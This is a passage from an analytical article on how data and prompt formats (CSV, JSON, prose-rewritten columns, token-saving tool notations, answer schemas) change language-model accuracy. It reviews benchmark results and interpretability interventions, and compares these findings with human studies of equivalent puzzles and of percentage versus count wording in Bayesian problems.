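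Users have to find the best format separately for each service and task, and check it again when the service changes. On MedQA, Alibaba's service was slightly more accurate with CSV than with TXT, while JSON lowered its accuracy by 16.56 points.

Converting a CSV file to Markdown changes both the file's route through the service and the text the model receives. It would help just as much if the parser worked perfectly and the model had trouble with CSV. The success of routing therefore doesn't confirm that the errors originate in document processing, although Zhang and colleagues take it to.

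### Columns rewritten as prose

In a system that answers questions by writing SQL, the query engine also handles the data before the answer appears. Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025), in *Same Content, Different Representations*, tested how such systems cope when some columns of a table become sentences. GPT-4o chose suitable columns and wrote five sentence templates for each combination, and people corrected the templates lightly. A program then filled in the values, put the sentences in a new column and deleted the original columns. The staff list might become:

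| name | description |
| --- | --- |
| Ana | Works in Sales and earns 41. |
| Ben | Has a salary of 52 in the Legal department. |
| Chi | Earns 47 as a member of Sales. |

The researchers compared three kinds of system on about 1,600 questions. Some models read the whole table and answered directly. Two systems using GPT-4o wrote SQL queries. One was a simple system, and the other was XiYan, for which Gao and colleagues developed M-Schema. Two hybrids, H-STAR and Weaver, combined SQL with direct reading. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with a human on 96 of 100 sampled cases.

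| System | Method | Original table | With prose | Loss (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Direct reading | 45.4% | 41.9% | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Direct reading | 52.1% | 50.8% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | Direct reading | 38.2% | 36.7% | 1.5 |
| Simple SQL system | SQL | 69.1% | 38.7% | 30.5 |
| XiYan | SQL | 69.6% | 24.1% | 45.5 |
| H-STAR | Hybrid | 49.5% | 47.1% | 2.3 |
| Weaver | Hybrid | 62.2% | 57.7% | 4.5 |

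The SQL systems were the most accurate on the original tables and lost the most accuracy on the rewritten ones, in both cases because they rely on columns. A query engine compares every value in a column exactly, however long the column is. On one question about the youngest user in a table with hundreds of rows, the simple SQL system found the right person, while the models that read the table directly returned arbitrary ones. But `ORDER BY salary` fails if there is no `salary` column, even if every salary is still in the table. A query could search the sentences for numbers, but it would need to cover every wording, and the model in the simple system received only a few example values from each column.

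A system that is highly sensitive to input format can still be the better choice. On multi-step questions about tables with at least 100 rows, presenting the data as prose lowered the simple SQL system's accuracy from 62.6% to 38.0%. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed, from 21.3% to 20.5%, but it was lower than the SQL system's in both formats.

Direct reading also does better with a stronger model. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro separately and published its results by type of question. Weighted by the number of questions, its average score was about 69% on the original tables and 64% on those rewritten with prose. It roughly matched the SQL systems on the original tables and beat every system in the main comparison on the rewritten ones. However, its score fell by about 4.7 points, more than the scores of the weaker direct readers. A stronger model might improve the SQL systems too,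 but it still couldn't write a query that sorts by a column missing from the table.

### Tools and token-saving notations

An agent that uses tools exchanges structured data with other software many times. The prompt describes the available tools, the model writes a call to one of them, and a program parses the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt. The model then writes another call or its final answer. The tool descriptions, calls and results are usually written in JSON.

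*Notation Matters* replaces JSON with TOON or with TRON, which defines a repeated structure once and then lists only the values:

```
class A: name,department,salary
[A("Ana","Sales",41),A("Ben","Legal",52),A("Chi","Sales",47)]
```

In the first experiment, the tool descriptions and results were in the new notation, but the model still wrote its calls in JSON. In the second, the model also had to write its calls in the new notation. Comparing the two experiments separates difficulty in reading a notation from difficulty in writing it. The researchers tested four open models on four benchmarks, running Qwen3-32B both with and without reasoning.

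On BFCL, which compares each call with a reference call, changing the input alone gave these accuracies:

| Model | JSON | TOON | TRON |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 88.8% | 52.7% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 93.0% | 90.2% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 93.3% | 63.1% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 82.7% | 51.1% | 42.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 85.5% | 81.5% | 76.9% |

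Reasoning helped Qwen3-32B a great deal with TOON, but the DeepSeek model lost over 30 points even though it also reasons before answering. A new notation sometimes helped, as on another benchmark where TRON raised Mistral's accuracy by 17 points from a very low starting point.

The paper recommends TRON as a replacement for JSON when an agent has many similar tools, citing token savings of up to 27% and accuracy within 14 points of JSON. Both figures are averages over the four benchmarks, and they make TRON look better than it is. On MCP-Universe, every model scored below 10% with JSON, so accuracy could not fall far. The 27% saving is for Qwen3-32B without reasoning, and most of it comes from BFCL, where the model used 60% fewer tokens but its accuracy nearly halved. The other four configurations used 1 to 21% more tokens on BFCL with TRON. Qwen3-32B may therefore have saved tokens mainly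 by leaving tasks unfinished.

Models also had trouble writing tool calls in the new notations. When a task needed several calls at once, accuracy fell to nearly zero for most combinations of model and notation. In multi-step tasks, a call that the parser couldn't read led to another round of reasoning, which could use more tokens than the notation saved. On MCP-Universe, Qwen3-32B with reasoning used 41% more tokens with TOON than with JSON, and its success rate fell from 5.7% to 1.1%.

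The parser can also cause failures. In pilot runs, it rejected replies from Qwen3 and DeepSeek because they began with reasoning, and replies from Llama because they were inside Markdown code fences. Without a correction, whole sets of runs would have scored zero, whatever the models had answered. None of the models was among the strongest even when the paper appeared in May 2026, so the size of the losses may not apply to current models.

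### Locating the fault

A developer who controls the whole system can separate its parts by recording what passes between them:

1. Log the complete text that reaches the model, just before the model receives it, and the raw reply before any program parses it.
2. Compare the logged text with the original data. If rows, headers or values are missing, the fault is in the parser or the splitter.
3. If nothing is missing, send the logged text directly to the same model several times, with the same settings. If the errors persist, the model has trouble with the text in that form. If they disappear, look for an intermittent failure or for something the direct test left out, such as a tool.
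4. Write the same content in the format that worked, and send that directly too. This confirms whether the form of the text makes the difference.

For a system that writes SQL, the log should also contain each query and the database engine's response. When a query fails, the developer can then run a correct one on the same data. If that fails too, a better model won't help until the data change. For an agent, the developer should count calls that the parser rejects separately from calls to the wrong tool.

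Commercial services often don't reveal the text that reaches the model. A tester can still read the file with a short program and paste its contents into the prompt, which Anthropic's documentation demonstrates. Suppose this gives the following accuracies:

| | TXT | CSV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uploaded file | 95% | 65% |
| Pasted into the prompt | 94% | 91% |

Using CSV lowers the score by 30 points when the service handles the file, but by only 3 when the model receives the raw text. About 27 points of the loss therefore depend on the upload. The comparison shows that the model can read the CSV text, but not which component failed, because the service may send the file to a Python program.

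The tester should alternate between formats. Otherwise a temporary fault in the service could affect only one format and look like format sensitivity. The date of the test also matters, because companies change how they handle files. In August 2025, Anthropic told developers to convert CSV and Markdown files to plain text and include the text in the message. By November 2026, developers could also upload these files directly if they labelled them as plain text.

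## Finding out why a format changes the answer

Suppose that, according to the log, the whole staff list reached the model in both CSV and JSON, and repeated runs confirm that the model does worse with one of them. The cause must then lie in how the model processes the text. Several explanations are possible, and they predict different results.

| Explanation | What it predicts | A test that would isolate it |
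| --- | --- | --- |
| Token boundaries: the format splits names and numbers into different tokens | Only changes that alter the tokens of the content do harm | Feed in the same characters, split into tokens in two ways |
| Familiarity: the format is rare in the training data | Rare formats do worse, and training on them closes the gap | Train copies of one model on different formats |
| Distance: a value is far from its label | Errors increase with table length, unless the format repeats the labels | Move the labels closer without changing the length of the text |
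| Shared capacity: handling the form uses resources that the task also needs | The format does no harm on easy questions and a lot on questions the model can only just solve | Keep the formats fixed and vary the difficulty |
| Copied templates: the model follows the pattern of the solved examples | The format of the examples matters as well as that of the question | Change the format of the examples and the question separately |

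Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, putting quotation marks around every cell changes the tokens, makes the text less familiar and moves values further from their labels.

Researchers often can't tell which explanation is right from accuracy alone, so some examine the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, between 16 and 64 in most of the models discussed here. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called an activation. A step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's activation, and the attention weights set how much comes from each one.

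Recording these numbers while a model answers questions shows only a correlation. If a model attends more to the right cell when its answer is correct, the attention may have helped, or the question may have been easy. Researchers get much better evidence of a cause from an intervention, in which they change the numbers and see whether the answer changes. Both methods require access to the numbers inside the model, so the internal measurements below come from open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the interventions from models with at most 8 billion.

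### Token boundaries

Token boundaries can't be the whole explanation. The padding in *Brittlebench* left the words of the question alone, yet it greatly lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy.

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, tested changes that do alter the content's tokens. They rewrote the numbers in 336 arithmetic word problems, changing "$5" to "5 dollars", for example, or "60%" to "60 percent". In another 341 they replaced people's names, which isn't a change of format. They counted a flip when a model solved the original problem but failed the rewritten one.

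| Model | Flips with new number notation | Flips with new names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 27.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.8% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 18.2% |

These rates are surprisingly high. Mistral can't have solved more than 36.9% of the problems with rewritten numbers, because it failed 63.1% of them after solving the originals. Strict matching could account for some of these failures, if "5 dollars" in a problem makes a model more likely to answer "18 dollars" instead of 18. The flip rates also leave out problems that went from wrong to right, so they don't show how much accuracy fell. And "5 dollars" contains a new word, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of token boundaries.

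To find where the errors begin, Han and colleagues used activation patching on 60 flipped problems per model:

1. Run the original problem and save the activations.
2. Run the rewritten problem, but at one layer replace the activations of the tokens that differ with the saved ones.
3. Check whether the model now gets the right answer.
4. Repeat this for each layer.

Patching corrected Llama-3's answers to 43 of the 60 problems, Mistral's to 3 and Qwen's to none. Han and colleagues conclude that Llama-3's errors pass through a few identifiable layers, while those of the other two models are spread out.

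The result for Qwen is odd, though, because replacing the altered tokens' activations right after the first layer almost restores the original problem. The model had solved that problem, so one would expect at least a few rescues in any model. Perhaps the tokens in the two versions didn't line up, since "$5" and "5 dollars" can have different numbers of tokens. The Llama-3 result is decent evidence that its errors began with the altered tokens, but the other two results give little evidence of where the errors began.

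Another intervention switched off one component of one layer at a time. This rescued up to 29 of Qwen's 60 problems, but success at any of the model's 28 layers counted, so some rescues may have been luck. The researchers also tried a single correction for all problems, adding the average difference between original and rewritten problems to the activations. This fixed only 12.2% of the flips for Llama-3, 7.2% for Qwen and 5.2% for Mistral, even where patching could rescue most problems individually.

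### Familiarity

A model has probably seen far more Markdown tables than sideways CSV files. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, derive a limit on how badly a model can do on a prompt z that differs from those in its training data. Roughly:

```
error(z) ≤ C × κ^(L²) × (largest error on any training prompt)
```

C is a constant. κ is greater than 1 and reflects how far the prompt is from the training prompts. L measures how sharply the error can change between similar prompts, and is large when the solved examples leave the task unclear. For instance, "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" could be a list of capitals or of largest cities, and the two readings give different answers for the USA. If κ is 2, the factor κ^(L²) is 2 when L is 1 and 16 when L is 2. The formula therefore allows an unfamiliar format to increase the error more when the examples are ambiguous.

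This is only an upper limit, so the error could grow with distance, but the proof doesn't show that it does. The proof also uses a straight line from one prompt to another, and it's hard to say what lies halfway between a CSV file and a JSON file.

Training a model on the difficult format is a better test. In the *FREB-TQA* experiments, extra training on transposed tables removed only part of the older systems' losses, so the rest either had another cause or would have needed much more training to remove.

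A new notation can greatly lower a model's accuracy, but unfamiliarity alone isn't enough to do so. TRON nearly halved Qwen3-32B's accuracy on tool calls when the model answered without reasoning. But on small tables, models did as well with LTEM, which resembles Markdown, as with established notations, although they can't have seen much LTEM before.

### Distance between a value and its label

If models make errors because a value is far from its label, they should make fewer with JSON, which repeats the labels in every row, than with LaTeX or Markdown, especially in long tables.

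*TABQAWORLD* compares attention across these three formats in a compressed version of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers recorded attention from the position where the model was about to answer and averaged it over all 36 layers.

| Measure | JSON | LaTeX | Markdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 72.2% | 70.7% | 71.2% |
| Attention to a table token, relative to an average prompt token | 51.6% | 36.3% | 36.7% |
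| Attention to a header token, relative to a data token | 1.29 | 1.95 | 2.10 |
| Entropy of attention within the table | 4.71 | 5.13 | 5.14 |

(Entropy is low when attention concentrates on a few tokens and high when it is spread out.)

The paper's interpretation is that repeated labels let the model understand each row separately, without looking back at a distant header. The averages fit this but show only a correlation, and the difference in accuracy is tiny. The percentages correspond to 143, 140 and 141 correct answers out of 198.

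Comparing right and wrong answers within each format also gives evidence against this interpretation. With LaTeX and Markdown, a table token received more attention when the model was wrong (43% of the average) than when it was right (34%). The paper treats a low ratio of header to data attention as a good sign, but in all three formats the ratio was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

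Comparing accuracy by table size tests the distance explanation more directly, and the results also count against it. Across several models and datasets, JSON scored 1.2 points higher than Markdown on the smallest tables (up to 263 tokens), but 4.8 points lower on tables of 513 to 816 tokens and 1.6 points lower on tables of 817 to 1,695. JSON's repeated labels also push the rows farther apart.

The best evidence that distance matters is still the large gap Ma and colleagues found between row-by-row and column-by-column text. Their test changed the input and involved all the cells of a row or column, not only a value and its label.

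### Attention to the table, layer by layer

An average over 36 layers could hide differences between them. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examined the layers separately in 16 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 2,000 questions and claims about tables. Early layers spread their attention over the whole table, and middle layers concentrated it on a few cells. In late layers attention spread out again, while the table's contribution to the output grew. When Llama-3.1-8B was asked which nation won the most gold medals, layer 14 of 32 focused on the cell "China" and the header "Gold".

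The researchers then took five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and blocked all attention to the table in a quarter of the layers at a time. Blocking it in the first or second quarter lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points. Blocking it in the last quarter lowered the accuracy of TAMA, a model trained for tables, by only 6.5 points, and the other models in the Llama family also lost little accuracy. The two Qwen models did badly whichever quarter the researchers blocked.

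This shows that the models need access to the table in the first half of their layers, but not that they need to concentrate on particular cells, because the block removed all access. The evidence for concentration is a correlation. On 200 lookup questions, the researchers checked whether the correct cell was among the 20 that received the most attention in layers 10 to 15. When it was, Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly 65.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 71.2%. The test is lenient, since 20 cells is nearly half of the 42 data cells in the table of gold medals.

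Wang and colleagues have only correlational evidence for the comparison of formats. Attention was more spread out with HTML than with Markdown, and they suggest that the tags draw some of it away from the cells. Part of the difference may simply come from HTML using more tokens. Attention spread evenly over N tokens has an entropy of ln N, so a table with 40% more tokens, like the HTML versions in the *LTEM* tests, can have an entropy 0.34 higher even if nothing else changes.

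The wider spread also didn't make the answers worse. When Wang and colleagues had five models answer without reasoning, three were slightly more accurate with HTML and two with Markdown, and the largest gap was 2.1 points.

### Limited capacity

Two studies examine whether handling a format takes resources away from solving the problem. Both vary the requested output format but not the input format. Writing valid JSON is a different task from reading it, so the results apply to input format only by analogy.

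Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, had four models solve 100 hard maths problems and return the answer in JSON. The light schema asked for the reasoning and the answer. The heavy one also asked for the known values, the approach and a check of each step, and its instructions ran to 1,774 characters instead of 117. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | Free text | Light schema | Medium schema | Heavy schema |
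| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

Fan's explanation is that a model has to keep track of brackets, fields and quotation marks while it reasons, and that a model near its limits can't do both well.

Haiku's fall from 90.3% to 55.3% is the most dramatic result, but it's weak evidence for this because most of the loss came from the 2,048-token limit on answers. In the heavy schema, 49% of Haiku's answers hit that limit, and almost all of those were wrong. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0% in the heavy schema, against 88.7% for free text in the same set of tests.

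GPT-4o-mini is a cleaner case because none of its answers hit the limit, and a higher limit raised its score only from 34% to 36%. Long instructions weren't the main problem either, since the model scored 53.7% with a prompt that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. When it solved the problem in free text first and then wrote the JSON, it scored 56.7%, close to its normal score. So reasoning inside the heavy schema does harm this model. It is less clear whether the cause is a shortage of capacity, since nobody measured capacity directly. The schema may also lead a model to reason less well in other ways. Of the 81 answers that became wrong with the heavy schema, 30 left out reasoning steps.

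When Fan later repeated the heavy condition, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its other scores stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the commercial service, but a change that affects only the heavy schema is hard to separate from an effect of format. If the later scores are right, the contrast mostly disappears between weak models and Sonnet, which is supposed to be the strong model with capacity to spare. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points with JSON on competition maths, but that is 7 problems out of 133 and could be chance (p = 0.09).

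Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, asked ten models for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX on maths, science and logic problems. These are the average changes from free text when the prompt requested a format but no software enforced it:

| Model | Weights | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | −5.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Open | −6.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Open | −0.9 |
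| OLMo 3 7B | Open | −3.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Open | −3.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Open | −4.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | Closed | −5.2 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Closed | +2.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | +1.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Closed | +2.5 |

All six open models lost accuracy, while three of the four closed models gained a little. Size doesn't explain the pattern well, because the 3-billion-parameter model lost less than Qwen3-32B.

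Haiku 4.5 seems to behave very differently in the two studies, mostly because the schemas differ. Lee and colleagues used a schema with only some reasoning and an answer. Fan's light schema was similar, and it didn't hurt Haiku's performance either.

Many services enforce a format by blocking every token that would break it, but when a format affects a model's results, it usually does so even without this blocking. Lee and colleagues compared the same prompts with and without it. Among open models, 39 combinations of model, task and format showed a significant effect, and 36 of them already showed one when the prompt only requested the format. The exception among the closed models was GPT-5.4-nano, which lost 59 points on maths when the software enforced XML.

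When the open models answered freely and then reformatted their answers, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2. This supports the idea that reasoning and formatting interfere with each other when a model does both at once. Also, 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free ones, and correct answers turned wrong least often when the two were about the same length. This is a correlation, but it suggests that models may lose accuracy because they write out less of their reasoning, while the brackets themselves have little effect.

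If the capacity explanation also holds for input, a model with room to reason should depend less on format. The evidence is mixed, since reasoning helped Qwen3-32B a great deal with TOON but barely made Claude Opus 4.5 more robust in *Brittlebench*. A better test would be to ask a model easy and hard questions about the same table in several notations and check whether the gap between notations grows with difficulty.

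### Templates copied from examples

The solved examples in a few-shot prompt show a model both what to do and what an answer looks like. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) tried to separate the two in four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, mainly Llama-3.2-3B. It used activation transplanting, which moves activations from a prompt for one task into a prompt for another.

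Suppose five examples in one prompt turn words into capitals ("cat" becomes "CAT"), and five examples in another repeat them ("cat" becomes "cat cat"). The transplant works like this:

1. Run ten different prompts with the capitals task, and average the activations at each position in the examples.
2. Run a prompt with the repetition task, and at one layer overwrite the activations of its examples with those averages.
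3. Check whether the model now answers the new question in capitals. If it does, the task has transferred.

Overwriting a single position never worked at any of the 28 layers, even though a simple classifier could tell from the activation at the last example token which task the prompt contained, with 100% accuracy. Finding information in an activation is therefore not enough to show that changing it there will change the answer. Overwriting all the example tokens at layer 8 worked in 96% of 50 trials. Overwriting only the example answers worked in 94%, and overwriting only the example questions never worked.

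Most pairs of tasks gave much weaker results. Over 56 combinations of eight tasks, the average transfer rate was 16.7%, and only seven combinations reached 50%. Cheng and Zhang argue that what moves is a template for the output, such as "one word" or "a word, a separator and a word", and not an abstract idea of the task. To test this, they transplanted between tasks that have the same operation and different output formats:

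| Output in the first task | Output in the second task | Transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAT | CAT. | 0% |
| 5 | five | 0% |
| word word | word, word | 90% |

Adding one full stop was therefore enough to reduce transfer to 0%. Both tasks put the word in capitals, so the only thing left to transfer was the missing full stop. The result shows that the transplant failed to remove the full stop, but it doesn't show whether the model represents "use capitals" in the same way in both prompts. The transplant may also have failed because of token counts. If "CAT." has one more token than "CAT", the transplant could have left the full stops in the examples untouched for the model to copy. This doesn't so easily explain the failure with "5" and "five".

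Transplants between two versions of a sentiment task, one with the labels "positive" and "negative" and the other with "good" and "bad", worked 95 to 100% of the time, so the template isn't just the exact words either. The order of the activations also mattered less than one might expect, at least according to the paper's results table, which gives a transfer rate of 55% for the capitals and repetition tasks after the researchers shuffled the positions. The paper's text gives the rate as 0%.

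So the answers in the examples, including their form, do influence these small models. This fits the tests by Sui and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 no longer did better with HTML than with other formats when the prompt had no solved example. This matters for testers because changing a prompt from CSV to JSON usually changes the examples as well as the question.

Tong and colleagues show theoretically that the maximum effect of an instruction template on the model's output probabilities generally shrinks exponentially as correct examples are added to the prompt. The result doesn't hold if the examples come with different wrong instructions. It also doesn't establish how many examples are enough, and five weren't enough in the FormatSpread experiments.

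### Whether the formats converge inside the model

If a model recovers the same content from two formats, its activations for the two should become more alike at some layer. Wang and colleagues plotted the activations for Markdown and HTML tables in two dimensions, and the two groups moved closer together in deeper layers. They infer that early layers process the format and deeper ones process the meaning. The plot is weak evidence for this, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two can distort the distances between activations.

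*Isotropy Cliffs* (Coskun, Rottach and colleagues, 2026) measured isotropy in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters as they answered multiple-choice questions in four prompt formats. Isotropy is high if the activations for different questions vary about equally in every dimension, and low if most of the variation is in a few. In every model, it rose through the early layers and then dropped sharply between two neighbouring layers (23 and 24 in Qwen3-8B). At the same point, the activations separated into groups by answer letter. On one set of science questions, Qwen3-8B's answers were 33% accurate when read directly from the layer before the drop and 96% accurate when read from the layer after it.

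The drop persisted across the prompt formats, and accuracy was higher when the drop was steeper (a rank correlation of magnitude 0.84). Each data point combined a task, a format and a number of examples, so the correlation may reflect differences in task difficulty more than differences in format. Coskun and colleagues also raised isotropy just after the drop. This broke up the groups and significantly lowered accuracy, so the drop seems to matter for choosing an answer.

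But the groups are answer letters, and a model can go through the same final step of choosing a letter in two formats even if it misread the table in one of them. A more direct test would run the same question in JSON, where the model gets it right, and in CSV, where it doesn't, and then copy the activations for Ben's salary from the JSON run into the CSV run, one layer at a time. If that corrected the answer, the model had misread the cell in CSV. If it didn't, the error would more likely be in a later step, such as comparing the salaries or finding Ben's department.

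## Whether format sensitivity shows a lack of understanding

An experiment like that could locate an error inside the model. People who cite format tests often want to draw the larger conclusion that a model whose answers change with the format never understood the content.

### The argument

Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. A system that understands the content of an input gives the same answer in any format.
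2. This model gives different answers when only the format changes.
3. So the model doesn't understand the content.
4. A system that answers without understanding the content must be using features of the written form.
5. So the model relies on surface patterns.

Dönder and colleagues drew this kind of conclusion from their comparison of schema formats. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, come close to stating premise 1 for computer code. They write that maintaining a program requires understanding it well enough to predict its behaviour "regardless of how exactly it is coded". They gave models short Python functions with an input and asked for the output. Then they rewrote the functions without changing the result, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. In a separate test, they gave the variables common but irrelevant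 names.

| Model | Original | Rewritten | Variables renamed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |

From these and other tests, Spiess and colleagues infer "limitations in the way all models understand code". The word "all" is hard to reconcile with the result for Gemini 3 Pro, which lost less than a point when the variables were renamed.

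GPT-5.2's 23-point loss also doesn't measure how much renaming a variable harms the model's grasp of a program. When the researchers later gave it the original functions and inputs with a longer instruction to pay attention to types and errors, it scored 76.2%. Changing the instruction therefore lowered the score about as much as changing the code had. Perhaps the model normally scores around 76% on such functions, and something about the original prompt and questions, such as memorised answers, lifted it to 99%. Or some setting of the commercial service may have changed between runs.

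### Why stability matters

Premise 1 has a good defence. The two routes to "Legal" showed that a correct answer on one version of the staff list can't establish whether a reader understood the list or matched a familiar pattern. A reader who understands who earns most can answer from any version of the list, whereas pattern matching works only when the pattern is present.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, turns this idea into a definition. An internal state of a system represents some feature of the world or of the input if four things hold:

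- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can use that information.
- Using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature.
- The state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

"Robust" means insensitive to minor changes in surrounding conditions, including changes the system never encounters. Yetman's example is a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder from many starting points. If the squirrel represents where the feeder is, one explanation covers every route. Otherwise, each route needs its own explanation. Similarly, if a model answers "Legal" whether the data is in CSV, JSON or HTML, the simplest explanation is that it recovered Ben's salary and department each time. A model that only looked up stored patterns would need a different pattern for each format.

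This supports inferring representation from stability. The argument about format sensitivity depends on inferring the absence of representation from instability. Yetman's definition doesn't support that inference, because its four conditions are together sufficient and Yetman takes no position on whether they are necessary. Yetman also separates robustness from success. Someone who always holds a map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but is still using the map. Likewise, a model that reads every CSV file one column to the left would fail on CSV and succeed on JSON, but it would still be using the content of the CSV.

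That example is also a counterexample to step 4. Trying to recover the content and making a mistake is a third possibility, besides understanding the content and matching the surface.

### People and equivalent puzzles

If premise 1 had no exceptions, it would also apply to people. Psychologists have tested this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three disks of different sizes on three pegs. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

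Other versions of the puzzle have the same structure but a different story. Three monsters of different sizes hold globes of different sizes, and each has to end up with the globe that fits. The monsters pass the globes around in the Move version, while in the Change version they keep their globes and change the sizes.

| Monster Move | Monster Change |
| --- | --- |
| Only one globe may move at a time. | Only one globe may change at a time. |
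| If a monster holds two globes, only the larger may move. | If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster's may change. |
| A globe may not go to a monster holding a larger globe. | A globe may not take the size of a larger monster's globe. |

In the Move version, the monsters correspond to the pegs and the globes to the disks. In the Change version, the monsters correspond to the disks and the three sizes to the pegs. Every position and every legal move in one version has a counterpart in the other.

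Yet the Change version took people about twice as long. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tested a wider set of versions in 1985. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) reports that the hardest version was up to 16 times as difficult as the easiest, which was the original puzzle with disks and pegs.

The proposed explanation for the difference in difficulty is working memory. To check a move in the Change version, a player has to imagine the globe at its new size and then compare it with another one, so they must always keep one more item in mind than in the Move version. Players started with a long series of slow moves that left them no closer to the goal. Once they had mastered the rules, they solved the rest in about a minute, and this last stage looked almost the same in every version. So players had the ability to solve every version, but took longer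 to start using it in the harder ones. An external aid can also help. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who could manipulate the Change puzzle directly solved it in half the time taken by people using pencil and paper.

These results concern time, and a slow solver still gets there. Format can also make people give wrong answers.

### Percentages and counts

In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave people problems like this one. The probability of breast cancer is 1% for a woman of forty who has routine screening. If she has cancer, the probability of a positive mammogram is 80%, and if she doesn't, it is 9.6%. What is the probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer?

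A second version uses counts. Of every 1,000 women, 10 have cancer. Of those 10, 8 get a positive result, and so do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. How many of the women with a positive result have cancer?

The calculations are:

```
percentages: 0.01 × 0.80 / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.078
counts:      8 / (8 + 95)                               = 0.078
```

Both kinds of problem also had a short version that gave only the two figures needed for the last step. When the problem uses counts, these figures are the 103 women in 1,000 who test positive and the 8 of those 103 who have cancer.

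Sixty students worked on 15 problems, each in two of the four versions, a week apart. An answer counted as correct only if the number was exact and the student's written work showed a valid method.

| | Three figures | Two figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentages | 16% | 28% |
| Counts | 46% | 50% |

One group of students answered both the version with three percentages and the version with two counts, and got 16% right with percentages and 50% right with counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that counts also helped physicians in all four diagnostic tasks tested, with 46% of their answers correct when they were given counts.

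Before this, psychologists had mostly used percentages, and some had concluded from people's errors that they lack any method for such problems. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage quote Kahneman and Tversky's verdict that the human judge of evidence "is not Bayesian at all." Critics of language models now make the same inference from failure in one format to a missing ability. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage answer this inference with an example. A system that returns mostly garbage when given Roman numerals to multiply may still multiply perfectly well in Arabic numerals.

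But the students' results aren't an excuse for every kind of format sensitivity. Part of the calculation is already done in the counts, because "8 women" is 80% of 1% of 1,000. The requested answer also changed, since a student given the two-figure counts could copy out "8 out of 103", while the percentage version asked for a single percentage (though the scoring accepted an unfinished division). In the terms used for tables, switching from percentages to counts is closer to a schema change that makes the query easier than to a notation change.

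### Where the comparison with people fails

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's second study offers a closer human comparison to changing the notation in a model's input. It compared a probability wording, "the probability is 80% that she will test positive", with a percentage wording, "80% of women with cancer test positive". The arithmetic is identical in both. Fifteen students gave 540 answers in each wording. They used a correct method in 66 answers with the probability wording and 60 with the percentage wording, a negligible difference. The test is weak, because each problem appeared in only one wording and very few answers were right in either.

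None of the experiments on people replaced a colon with a space, a change that greatly altered an older model's accuracy on one of the FormatSpread tasks. It would be very odd if an accountant named a different department because the staff list had bars between the columns instead of commas. The human results show that a reader can understand something and still do badly when the format adds work, but they don't show this for format changes that add no work.

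A more defensible version of premise 1 is therefore that a system that understands the content gives the same answer across formats that demand about the same work from that system. Computational equivalence, in Larkin and Simon's sense, depends on the reader, so a change that is trivial for testers may not be trivial for a model.

A person who finds a file awkward to read can also slow down, put a finger on the column and start again. A model that has to answer immediately can't do this, so it may give a wrong answer because of a difficulty that would only delay a person by ten seconds.

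### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists usually handle such cases by distinguishing competence, which is what a system knows or can do, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of an English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim", and the slip has another cause.

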